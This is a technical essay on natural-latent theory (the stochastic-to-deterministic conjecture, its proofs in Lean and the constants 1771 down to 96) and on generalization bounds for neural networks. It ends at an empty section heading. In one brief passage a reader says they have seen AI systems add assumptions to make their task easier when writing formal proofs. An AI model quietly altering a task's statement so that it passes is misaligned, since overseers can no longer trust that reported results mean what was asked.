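The translation theorem, with its factor of 3, applies to deterministic latents, but many of the theory's examples, such as the exact bias of a coin, are only stochastic. Wentworth and Lorell knew early on that deterministic latents gave a cleaner theory, but they wrote their first paper about stochastic ones because they wanted results general enough to apply to real systems. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that an approximate deterministic latent exists whenever an approximate stochastic one does, which would make the cleaner theory general enough.

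They conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent Λ has errors of at most ε, then the same two observables also have a deterministic natural latent, here called Γ, with errors of at most Cε. The factor C has to be the same for every distribution. Both kinds of latent have the same mediation error, but their redundancy errors differ:

| | Stochastic latent Λ | Deterministic latent Γ |
|---|---|---|
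| Mediation | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | I(X1;X2\|Γ) |
| Redundancy, given X1 | I(Λ;X2\|X1) | H(Γ\|X1) |
| Redundancy, given X2 | I(Λ;X1\|X2) | H(Γ\|X2) |

Wentworth and Lorell would have paid the bounty for a factor of 2 or 3, and they reserved judgement on anything much larger. The bound also had to hold when ε is large, so an approximation that works only for small errors would not have qualified.

### Why the exact case is easy

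If all of Λ's errors are zero, there is a short proof. Let Γ be the set of probabilities that someone would give to the values of Λ after seeing both observables. Exact redundancy means that someone who has seen only X1, or only X2, would give the same probabilities, so each observable determines Γ. Because Γ captures all the information the observables give about Λ, it mediates between them as well as Λ does.

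Suppose Λ is the species of a plant in the flower field combined with the rainfall in Honolulu. The probabilities then give the species with certainty and the same rainfall forecast for every plant, so Γ is equivalent to the species. Wentworth and Lorell show that every exact case has this form. The values of the observables fall into separate blocks, like the two species, and the observables are independent within each block.

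With approximate latents, the same construction produces far too much detail. Different numbers of heads in 1000 flips lead to slightly different probabilities for the coin's bias, so Γ would be the number of heads and would need rounding. In a comment on the bounty, Alfred Harwood suggested writing the bias in binary and keeping only the leading digits, which the data determine well. But rounding also weakens mediation. Carol's two batches of 1000 flips share about 3.9 bits, so a label that records only whether the bias is above or below one half leaves at least 2.9 bits of dependence between them. Proving the conjecture requires showing that a good compromise always exists.

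### A proof with a factor of 9

In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof with C = 9. The proof relied on a lemma from another of Wentworth and Lorell's posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

Resampling a latent Λ means drawing a new value Λ' from the distribution of Λ given X2. Once X2 is known, X1 gives no further information about Λ', so one of the two redundancy errors is exactly zero. The lemma bounds the other by 9ε. The rest of the proof started from Λ', improved it until no error could be reduced without increasing another, and showed that merging some of its values then made it a function of the observables.

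The lemma's proof had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a version that is usually blank and shows the true value with a small probability z. This multiplies every error by z and leaves their ratios unchanged, so it is enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.
2. When errors are tiny, KL divergence is nearly proportional to the square of an ordinary distance, called the Hellinger distance.
3. Three short steps lead from the start of the argument to its end, and each has a length of at most √ε in suitable units. The whole distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

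Jeremy Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve the bound, and found that step 2 fails. The approximation holds only when the ratio of the two probabilities being compared is close to 1. Step 1 shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their difference becomes tiny but their ratio doesn't change. If one probability is a million times the other, their contribution to the KL divergence is about 6.4 times what the approximation gives, however small z is.

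### A rare warning light

A simple example shows how the lemma itself fails. A warning light comes on whenever a machine has a fault, and false alarms are as frequent as real ones. X1 records whether there is a fault, X2 records whether the light is on, and Λ equals X1. Let w be the probability that the light is on.

Λ is an excellent natural latent. It mediates perfectly between X1 and X2, and X1 determines it. X2 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ only when the light is on, so the only nonzero error is w bits.

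Now resample Λ from the light. When the light is on, Λ' is "fault" half the time, whether or not there is one. Sometimes, then, the machine is sound, the light is on and Λ' is "fault". This combination never occurs with the original latent, but with the resampled one it has a probability of w/4. A person who knows only that the machine is sound gives "fault" a probability of about w/4, so each such case costs about log2(4/w) bits. This grows without limit as the light becomes rarer:

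| Chance that the light is on | Redundancy error after resampling, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 1 in a million | 5.3 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10.3 |
| 1 in 10^30 | 25 |

No constant can therefore rescue the lemma. The conjecture survives, because the fault is already a deterministic latent with an error of only w.

Harwood and Gillen's own counterexamples also put nearly all the probability on one outcome. The first gave a ratio above 10, and Harwood, Gillen, Wentworth and Lorell soon had examples where the ratio goes to infinity. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests but had taken them for rounding errors in the software. One of the two critics at first assumed the same and spent a day looking for a bug. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth and Lorell gave a more than 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw for a large part of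 their theory.

Within weeks, Lorell proved a version of the lemma that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from two distributions to their midpoint. Its square root behaves like an ordinary distance, so the argument in step 3 works without approximation. After resampling, no error is more than 5 times the sum of the three original errors. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not add up across the parts of a graph as KL divergence does. It also never exceeds 1 bit, so it can't show the difference between a concept that loses one bit and one that loses a million.

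### How much better a noisy latent can be

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen went on to search for the true factor numerically. They report that the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

Two fair bits that disagree 11% of the time reach this ratio. The four possible pairs of bits form a square, 00, 01, 11, 10, in which neighbours share one bit. A deterministic latent assigns a label to each corner. Unless all four labels are the same, the label changes along at least two sides of the square. Each change adds 0.25 bits of redundancy error, because the bit that the two corners share doesn't determine the label. Any label that varies therefore has a total error of at least 0.5 bits. A constant label has no redundancy error, but it leaves all 0.5 bits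 of mutual information between the two bits unexplained.

A noisy latent Λ has a lower total error than any deterministic one. When the bits agree, Λ equals their common value with probability 95% and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, Λ is a fair coin flip. Its mediation error is 0.070 bits and each redundancy error is 0.103 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The best deterministic total is 1.82 times as large.

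For two bits that are each fair, Harwood and Gillen nearly proved that no latent does better than noisy ones of this type. They showed that small changes only increase the total error, but did not rule out a better latent elsewhere. Their automated searches over observables with three values each found ratios of up to about 1.79. Larger observables were harder to search reliably because the optimiser kept getting stuck in local optima. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

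### From 1771 to 96

That guess was right. Lorell spent about a month having language models write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and published the result in August 2026. For any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

for every latent Λ, with C = 1771.

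Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but that statement may differ from the one people had in mind. One reader had seen this happen even with fairly simple proofs and worried that it might have happened with Lorell's. Another agreed that this is a general concern, having seen AI systems add assumptions to make their task easier. But the second reader had already formalised the conjecture independently, without AI, and a little connecting code was enough to make Lorell's proof cover that version too.

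Anthropic's model Claude Fable soon lowered the constant to 698, and a later proof lowered it to 96. Lorell's tests had suggested a true value of about 1.838, but another contributor showed that C must be at least 1.948. The smallest valid constant is therefore between 1.948 and 96.

The theorem can be combined with the earlier one for translation. Suppose Alice's stochastic latent has three errors of at most ε each, and Bob's latent has a mediation error of at most ε. Lorell's theorem gives a deterministic latent Γ with a total error of at most 3Cε. Someone who knows Bob's latent then has at most (3C+1)ε bits of uncertainty about Γ:

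| C | Factor on ε | Bound when ε is 0.001 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.007 bits |
| 96 | 289 | 0.29 bits |
| 1771 | 5,314 | 5.3 bits |

Γ is also a reasonable replacement for Alice's original latent. Her latent determines Γ to within the same (3C+1)ε bits and, given Γ, provides at most (3C+2)ε more bits of information about the observables.

A contributor working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has extended the theorem to any number of observables. The proofs are also in Lean and cover weak redundancy, strong redundancy and the conditions in between, but their bound depends on the number of variables. Splitting the observables into two halves avoids that dependence here too, if the latent is redundant over the halves.

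### What the gap between 2 and 1771 means

The constant fell from 1771 to 96 without any change in how well deterministic latents perform. A proof like this usually chains several inequalities, and their factors multiply. If each of seven steps is loose by a factor of 3, the final constant is 2,187 times too large. This can happen even if every step is tight for some distribution, because no single distribution has to be the worst case for all seven.

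A large constant in the theorem is weak evidence that deterministic latents are much worse than stochastic ones. A proof with a large constant also does little to explain why the theorem is true, so one participant in the discussion of the proof wanted the constant as small as possible. If the best possible constant is 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with the problem.

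But the evidence for a value near 2 comes mostly from numerical searches, which had been badly wrong about the resampling lemma. Searches for that lemma's worst case found ratios of about 4 when the denominator was the sum of the two redundancy errors, and only about 1 when it also included the mediation error. The true ratio is unbounded in both cases. In the warning-light example, it passes 4 only when the light is rarer than about 1 in 24,000, and a search can easily miss probabilities that small. The searches for C have also missed worse cases, since the lower bound of 1.948 is above every ratio that Harwood and Gillen reported. But unlike the lemma's ratio, C now has a proven upper bound of 96.

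### Why the theorem adds the errors up

The bounty asked for a bound on each error separately, whereas Lorell's theorem bounds their sum. The theorem implies a bound on each error with an extra factor of 3. If each of Λ's errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so none of Γ's errors exceeds 3Cε.

The best latent can depend on whether the goal is to minimize the total error or the largest error. For the two bits that disagree 11% of the time, a latent that records only whether both bits are 1 has a total error slightly above 0.5 bits, but it splits the redundancy error evenly, so its largest error is 0.25 bits. No deterministic latent has a smaller largest error for these bits. The noisy latent's largest error is 0.103 bits, so the factor in the bounty's original form must be at least 2.4, which leaves little room within the "2 or 3" that the bounty asked for.

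A contributor hoped for a stronger theorem in which Γ has no more mediation error than Λ, and only the redundancy error grows by a constant factor. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 showed that this version is false, using a pair of bits like the ones above.

Suppose two bits share 0.5 bits of information, and Λ reveals the first bit 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. Λ then has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and redundancy errors of 0.005 bits and zero. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which is just over the limit. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, 100 times as much as Λ. If Λ reveals the bit 0.1% of the time, the factor is 1,000. It grows without limit as Λ reveals the bit less often, so no constant factor works in the theorem.

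The failure comes from the strict limit on mediation error. A noisy latent can mix two deterministic ones in any proportion, here a copy of the first bit and a constant, but a deterministic latent has to be one or the other. If the limit were even 0.005 bits looser, the constant would qualify. The example does not contradict the theorem about sums, because the constant and Λ each have a total error of 0.5 bits.

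### When a trivial latent does as well

Some deterministic latents exist for any two observables, whether or not the observables have a concept in common. Harwood worked out the errors of the simplest ones:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error given X1 | Redundancy error given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | I(X1;X2) | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | H(X1\|X2) |
| A copy of X2 | 0 | H(X2\|X1) | 0 |

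The theorem is informative only if C times the total stochastic error is below the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). Otherwise, its bound on the latent's error is at least as large as one of these three quantities.

This test is hard to pass when C is large. I(X1;X2) and H(X1|X2) sum to the entropy of X1, so the smaller of them is at most half that entropy, and the same is true for X2. With C = 2, the total stochastic error must therefore be below a quarter of the entropy of each observable. With C = 96 it must be below 1/192 of that entropy, and with C = 1771 below 1/3542. For a yes-or-no observable, these limits are at most about 0.25, 0.005 and 0.0003 bits.

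Harwood and Gillen had hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that a stochastic latent can never be much better than the best of the trivial ones. This seems to be true for two fair bits, but a reader pointed out that it fails for longer strings. Suppose two strings share the same k random bits in their first halves and have k independent random bits each in their second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, while each of the three trivial latents has an error of k bits.

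Adding copying mistakes to the example shows when the theorem helps. Suppose each shared bit is miscopied in the second string with probability δ. If the latent is the first string's version of the shared half, its total error is k × h(δ) bits, where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. This latent is deterministic, so we already know that one with this error exists. Attaching irrelevant noise to it makes it stochastic without changing its errors. Someone who knew only those errors would need the theorem to conclude that a good deterministic latent exists.

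The best trivial latent here is a constant, with an error of k × (1 − h(δ)) bits. The theorem guarantees a smaller error only if h(δ) is below 1/(C+1). With C = 1771, this means the strings can have at most about one mistake in 29,000 shared bits. With C = 96 the limit is about one in 1,100, and with C = 2 it is about one in 16.

With 1,000 shared bits, the totals are as follows:

| Rate of copying mistakes | Total error of the shared half | Bound with C = 2 | Bound with C = 96 | Bound with C = 1771 | Best trivial latent |
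|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.4 bits | 23 bits | 1,095 bits | 20,200 bits | 989 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 bits | 2.9 bits | 141 bits | 2,610 bits | 999 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 bits | 0.36 bits | 17 bits | 320 bits | 1,000 bits |

Reducing the constant from 1771 to 96 turns the bound in the middle row from vacuous to informative. In the top row, both constants are too large to give an informative bound, even though the strings agree on 99.9% of the shared bits.

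A coin of unknown bias is a harder case. Each of two batches adds about half a bit about the bias to what the other gives, so the total stochastic error is about 1 bit, and more flips do not reduce it. (A die has five free probabilities instead of one, so its total is about 5 bits.)

More flips make the trivial latents worse, because longer batches share more information. With 1000 flips per batch, a constant latent has an error of 3.9 bits, so C must be below 3.9 for the theorem to add anything. With a million flips, the error is 8.9 bits. Each doubling of the batch size adds half a bit, so with C = 96 the theorem becomes informative only above 10^58 flips per batch.

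A better stochastic latent than the bias would not change this much. Long batches of flips behave much like the two accurate thermometers in the post on exact prices, for which at least one error is always about 0.21 bits or more. Multiplying 0.21 bits by 96 gives 20 bits, well above the 8.9 bits for a constant latent. A factor of 2 would be informative with 1000 flips, because it would guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of about 2 bits, roughly half that of a constant latent.

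## Why most bounds for neural networks said nothing

Machine learning has a longer history of correct theorems with useless limits. A trained model's error on its training data is easy to measure, but the goal is low error on new data from the same source, called test error. The difference between the two errors is the generalization gap, and a generalization bound is an upper limit on it. Until 2017, the bounds that theorists could calculate for neural networks with more weights than training examples were vacuous, even though these networks often made few mistakes on new data.

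### A bound for a finite list of models

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data and then measures its error on n random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test error exceeds the measured error by more than s with probability at most e^(−2ns²). With 60,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

This does not apply to a trained model, because training picks the model after looking at the data. Any model may do well on the training data by luck, and a search through many models tends to find the lucky ones. The solution is to add up the probabilities, as with the fifty alarms. If there are M models to choose from, the probability that at least one has a gap above s is at most M × e^(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, gives

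gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), Alquier attributes the ln M term to having to learn which of the M models is best. ln M is also a description length, because it takes log2 M bits, or ln M nats, to specify which model training picked. Some models can have shorter descriptions than others. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the bound with ln(1/P) in place of ln M, where P is a probability assigned to the model before seeing the data. If models with shorter descriptions are given higher probabilities, the gap is at most about √(description length / number of examples).

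With 60,000 examples, a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most 7.6 percentage points. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, which raises the limit to about 1,360 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 10 points would take 1.1 billion examples.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

If weights can be any real numbers, the list of models is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds deal with this by using probability distributions over models. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use the following version, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

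D(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (D(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

- P, the prior, is a distribution over models that someone fixes before seeing the data. A poor choice of P makes the bound larger but not false.
- Q is the distribution over models after training. The bound holds for every Q at once, so training can choose Q freely.
- D(Q‖P) is the complexity term, the KL divergence from P to Q in nats.
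- The training error and test error are averages over models drawn from Q. The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with these probabilities.
- ln(n/δ) is the price of confidence, which is 14 nats for 60,000 examples and 95% confidence.

If P gives M models equal probability and Q puts all its probability on one of them, D(Q‖P) is ln M, as before. If the weights are continuous, putting all of Q's probability on one exact setting would make D(Q‖P) infinite. Q therefore has to spread its probability over a range of weights, and the bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q.

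If the training error is zero, the test error is at most 1 − e^(−c), where c is the right-hand side of the inequality. Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but looser limit, √(c/2). For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Complexity, D(Q‖P) | Limit on test error | Simpler limit, √(c/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nats | 0.19% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 nats | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| 10,000 nats | 15% | 29% |
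| 41,600 nats | 50% | 59% |
| 100,000 nats | 81% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 nats | 99.99999% | 289% |

Training uses one nat when it narrows a weight to 37% of its original range, so doing this for each of a million weights uses a million nats. Learning even this little about each weight makes the limit essentially 100%.

Random guessing between two equally common classes is wrong half the time, so the bound becomes vacuous once it reaches 50% error, which happens at 41,600 nats. This is 60,000 bits, or one bit per training example, exactly enough to store every label.

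### Counting parameters

Older bounds were based on the complexity of the whole set of models that a network can represent. The best-known measure of this complexity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the set can label in every possible way.

For neural networks, the VC dimension is usually at least the number of parameters, so a bound below 100% requires at least as many examples as parameters. Dziugaite and Roy give the example of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A first layer of 72 units is enough to make the bound vacuous, because each unit has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, giving about 56,000 weights in that layer alone.

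Better estimates of the VC dimension would not help much. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives that, for networks of simple on–off units with p parameters, the VC dimension is also at most of the order of p log p. The parameter count is therefore roughly the right measure of what such networks can represent, but it is a poor guide to what they learn.

In the 1990s Peter Bartlett showed that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. Bounds based on the size of the weights, called norm-based bounds, became the standard explanation of why large networks generalize. Dziugaite and Roy calculated some of the best of these bounds for networks trained on real data and found that they were vacuous, though many theorists had expected them to be only somewhat loose.

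### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a large class of bounds could not have worked. They trained standard image classifiers twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones, which make learning impossible. They used two sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The results below are for networks of the Inception type, without the usual techniques against overfitting:

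| Data and labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 0% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 0% | 90% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 0.5% | 40% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 4.8% | 99.9% |

Training on the random labels required no change to the training settings and took only slightly longer. The networks even fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

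Memorizing the labels takes little of a network's capacity. The 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, and the network has 1.65 million weights, so it needs to store only a tenth of a bit per weight. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d features each.

This rules out any useful bound that depends only on the set of models and the number of examples. The two CIFAR-10 experiments use the same network and the same number of images, so such a bound gives the same limit for both. That limit must be at least 90% to be true for random labels, but the gap for the true labels is only 14%.

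VC bounds fail for this reason, and so do bounds based on the Rademacher complexity of the whole set, which measures how well the set's models can fit random labels. The same argument applies to uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change the result. Uniform stability depends on the training algorithm as well as the models, but not on the labels.

Techniques for preventing overfitting do not explain the difference. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels when trained with two of them, dropout and weight decay. The CIFAR-10 network classified 86% of new images correctly without any such techniques, compared with 89% with them.

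The argument does not apply to PAC-Bayes bounds because they depend on which model training finds, as Lotfi and colleagues explain. If a network fits all of 60,000 random yes-or-no labels, its complexity term must be at least about 41,600 nats, since otherwise the theorem would guarantee a test error below 50%. The term need not be that large for true labels.

One response to the experiment was that training effectively chooses from a much smaller and simpler set of models than the network can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this cannot be the whole explanation. If that set were simple, training on random labels would leave a high training error, but the same algorithm fits random labels almost perfectly. A theory of this kind therefore has to consider which models the algorithm finds for a particular kind of data.

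### Only the models that training finds

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that uniform convergence can fail even in its most favourable form.

"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" first examined norm-based bounds that take account of the trained weights. Its experiments used networks with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on different amounts of MNIST data until they classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. With n training images, the test error fell in proportion to 1/n^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. If both trends hold, 16 times as much data cuts the test error to 30% of its earlier value and makes the bound at least 6.6 times as large.

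Training on more data moves the weights further from their starting values, which makes the bounds grow. This effect was strongest when training used one example at a time and weaker with larger batches. Norm-based bounds remain generally vacuous, according to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), and some are higher for networks that generalize better.

These bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning that the gap between training and test error is small for every model in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter made the set as small as possible by keeping only the models that the algorithm finds on typical data from the actual source. In their examples, all these models have almost no test error, but the bound is still close to 100%.

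The simplest example is a classifier that adds up its training examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Each input has a few coordinates that show its class and very many that contain only noise.

1. On a new example, the class coordinates contribute 4 points towards the right answer. If there are 1,000 noise coordinates for every training example, the noise contributes only about 1 point either way. The classifier is wrong about once in 25,000 cases.
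2. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 points towards the right answer, because the classifier's weights include that example's own noise.
3. Now reverse the noise in every training example but keep the labels. The noise contributes 32 points towards the wrong answer, which outweighs the 4 points from the class coordinates. The classifier gets every example wrong.
4. Noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the reversed data set is just as likely as the original.

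A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of unlikely data sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every model. Each model has its own reversed data set, and together these are far too many to exclude. The bound therefore has to cover a model that has almost no test error but gets every example in a typical data set wrong, so no uniform convergence bound can be much below 100% in this case.

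Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with a hidden layer of 100,000 units. They trained it to tell which of two spheres a point was on, where the spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell steadily. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all the moved points wrong. Its boundary between the classes was simple overall but bent around each training point.

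Their result also covers the usual PAC-Bayes bounds in these examples, though it does not rule out useful bounds when training explicitly limits the weights. In the classifier with noise coordinates, setting the noise weights to zero gives a model with few parameters and a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier. Later work recovered uniform convergence in similar cases, but *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that this work had to study a substitute model or a restricted problem.

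### Measuring what the model reveals about its data

Another approach measures complexity by how much a trained model reveals about its training data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a simple bound of this kind. If S is the training data, W is the trained model, and the loss on each example is between 0 and 1, then

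average gap ≤ √(I(S;W) / 2n)

where the mutual information I(S;W) is in nats. The proof compares two situations:

1. Pair each trained model with the data it was trained on. Its average error on that data is the training error.
2. Pair the model with a fresh data set instead. Its average error is now the test error.
3. The KL divergence between these two kinds of pair is exactly I(S;W). As with Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence limits how much the two averages can differ. Averages over more examples vary less, which is why n appears in the denominator.

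If there are only k possible models, the mutual information I(S;W) is at most ln k, which gives a bound much like the one for a finite list. But I(S;W) also depends on the algorithm and the data, so the random-label argument does not apply. A network may need less information to fit true labels than to fit random ones, which it has to store.

I(S;W) is also the average PAC-Bayes complexity term for the best possible prior, and that prior is the average of Q over all data sets. If I(S;W) is too large, no other prior can lower the average complexity term.

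For continuous data and an algorithm without randomness, I(S;W) can be infinite. A later version avoids this by starting with n pairs of examples and flipping a coin to decide which one of each pair to train on. It measures how much the model reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. This quantity, called conditional mutual information, is at most one bit per pair, so the bound is always finite, but it can be as high as 118%.

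### When the information is harmless

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) proved that both versions can fail for gradient descent on convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. With suitable settings, its gap on these problems shrinks as 1/√n, however many weights there are. Theorists can prove this by showing that the result of training changes little when they replace one example.

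In the counterexample, gradient descent reveals almost everything about the coin flips:

1. Each example is a very long string of random zeros and ones. The string is so long that some positions are zero in every training example. For 20 examples, the recipe gives about 630 million positions, and about 600 of them are zero throughout.
2. Gradient descent gives these positions a weight of 0.005 in size and leaves the others much closer to zero, so the weights reveal where they are.
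3. An example with a one in any of these positions cannot have been in the training data. This almost always identifies which example in a pair was used.
4. The model therefore reveals nearly one bit per pair. The bound stays the same size as n grows, while the true gap shrinks as 1/√n.

The information is harmless because the actual loss barely depends on it. But the theorem holds for any loss with the same limits, including one that counts an example as an error if it has a one in any of the 600 positions. With that loss, the training error would be zero and the test error almost 100%. A bound that uses only the amount of information must also hold for this loss.

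A common remedy is to add random noise to the final weights, which hides some of the information. Haghifam and colleagues show that this fails here because enough noise to hide the positions also ruins the model, as small errors in hundreds of millions of weights add up. The bound fails even if one chooses the amount of noise with full knowledge of the data's distribution. Standard PAC-Bayes bounds also fail on the same example.

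*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) showed that this difficulty also affects algorithms other than gradient descent. For any algorithm that learns convex problems well from few examples, there is a problem on which the information the model contains about its training data grows with the number of dimensions.

His example is one of the simplest learning problems: finding the point with the smallest average squared distance to random data points. Every coordinate of a good answer contains some information about the data. As dimensions are added, each coordinate affects the loss less but contains just as much information, so the total information grows while the gap does not. In d dimensions, the information bound for an algorithm that nearly minimizes the training loss is at least of the order of √d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms,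 1,000 examples in 100 million dimensions give a bound of 10, while the true gap is at most about 0.03. An ordinary uniform convergence bound works well on this problem, the reverse of what happened with Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, avoid these counterexamples by projecting the trained weights onto a random space with far fewer dimensions and rounding the result. Their bound combines the information in this compressed model with a term for how much its generalization gap differs from the original model's. Because compression removes the harmless information, the bound shrinks as 1/√n on the problems where the earlier bounds failed.

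### What the bounds had to cover

All these bounds are too high because they also cover cases that do not arise in the training they are supposed to explain, such as random labels, reversed noise or a loss that exploits harmless information. More careful proofs cannot fix this without further assumptions.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this limitation. The result covers any estimate of test error that uses only the training data, the trained model and the set of possible models. If the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, no such estimate can reliably come within about 12.5 percentage points of the truth for every algorithm and every source of data. Each estimate fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source in the analysis.

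A simple case shows how a figure like this can arise. Suppose half of all inputs never appear in the training data. If the algorithm happens to suit the task, the model may be right about all of them. If not, it may be wrong about half of them, which is a test error of 25%. The training data and the model can be identical in both cases, so the estimate must be the same, and it must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the two cases.

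Taking the algorithm into account does not fully solve the problem. Gastpar and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm learns a rich enough range of tasks, no bound for it can be tight for every source of data. They conclude that a tight bound in this setting requires suitable assumptions about the data or the algorithm, and suggest that future work focus on specific combinations of the two. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover. Testing the model on data held back from training avoids the problem but does not explain why the model generalizes.

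Some bounds are no longer vacuous because they cover far fewer possible weights. According to *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026), one successful approach considers only the weights that the algorithm visits during training. These can differ for every training set, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's smallest set of models still had to include those from all typical training sets.

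## How some generalization bounds became informative

Dziugaite and Roy, who calculated that the older bounds were vacuous, also produced one of the first useful bounds for a large network. Since 2017, researchers have extended these bounds from small digit classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. Most of the bounds depend on the ratio of a model's description length to the number of examples, so researchers have improved them by finding shorter descriptions, choosing better priors or counting more examples.

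### Optimizing the bound itself

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images. It had one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights. After ordinary training, they added a second stage that worked on the PAC-Bayes bound directly:

1. They centred the prior on the random weights from which training had started.
2. They replaced each trained weight with a bell curve around its value, so that the network draws fresh weights each time it runs.
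3. They used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths of the curves and make the bound as low as possible. Wider curves cost fewer nats but cause more mistakes.

The final distribution's KL divergence from the prior was 5,144 nats, or about a hundredth of a nat per weight. The bound on test error was 16.1%, and the measured error was 3.4%. The guarantee covers only the noisy network, not the ordinary network from the first stage, which had a lower error of 1.8%.

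With random labels, the same procedure gave a complexity term of more than 200,000 nats and a vacuous bound. The complexity term also grew with the size of the network, although the error did not. A network with 2.4 million weights had an error bound of 22.3% and a measured error of 3.5%.

An ordinary test on held-out data gives a much better guarantee. MNIST includes 10,000 test images. If a classifier gets 3.4% of them wrong, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that its true error is at most 4.6%.

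### Compressing the network

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues compressed a trained network to shorten its description. They removed the weights that mattered least, rounded the rest to a few values and encoded the result efficiently. They also counted fewer bits for weights whose exact values made little difference.

On MNIST, this reduced a network to about 6 kilobytes and gave an error bound of 46%, while the measured error was around 1%. On ImageNet, the effective size was about 350 kilobytes, or more than two bits per training image, and the bound was 96.5%. That bound was barely non-vacuous, since random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time. The compressed network got about a third of the images wrong.

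Lotfi and colleagues' *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) made the network compressible from the start. Training adjusted only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix turned into changes to all the weights. Anyone can regenerate the matrix and the starting weights from a random seed, so only the list has to be described. This lowered the error bounds to 11.6% on MNIST and 93.5% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 58.2%, or 35.1% when training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The bound is still valid with pretraining because the prior may depend on any data except the examples used to compute the bound.

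### Priors that have seen some of the data

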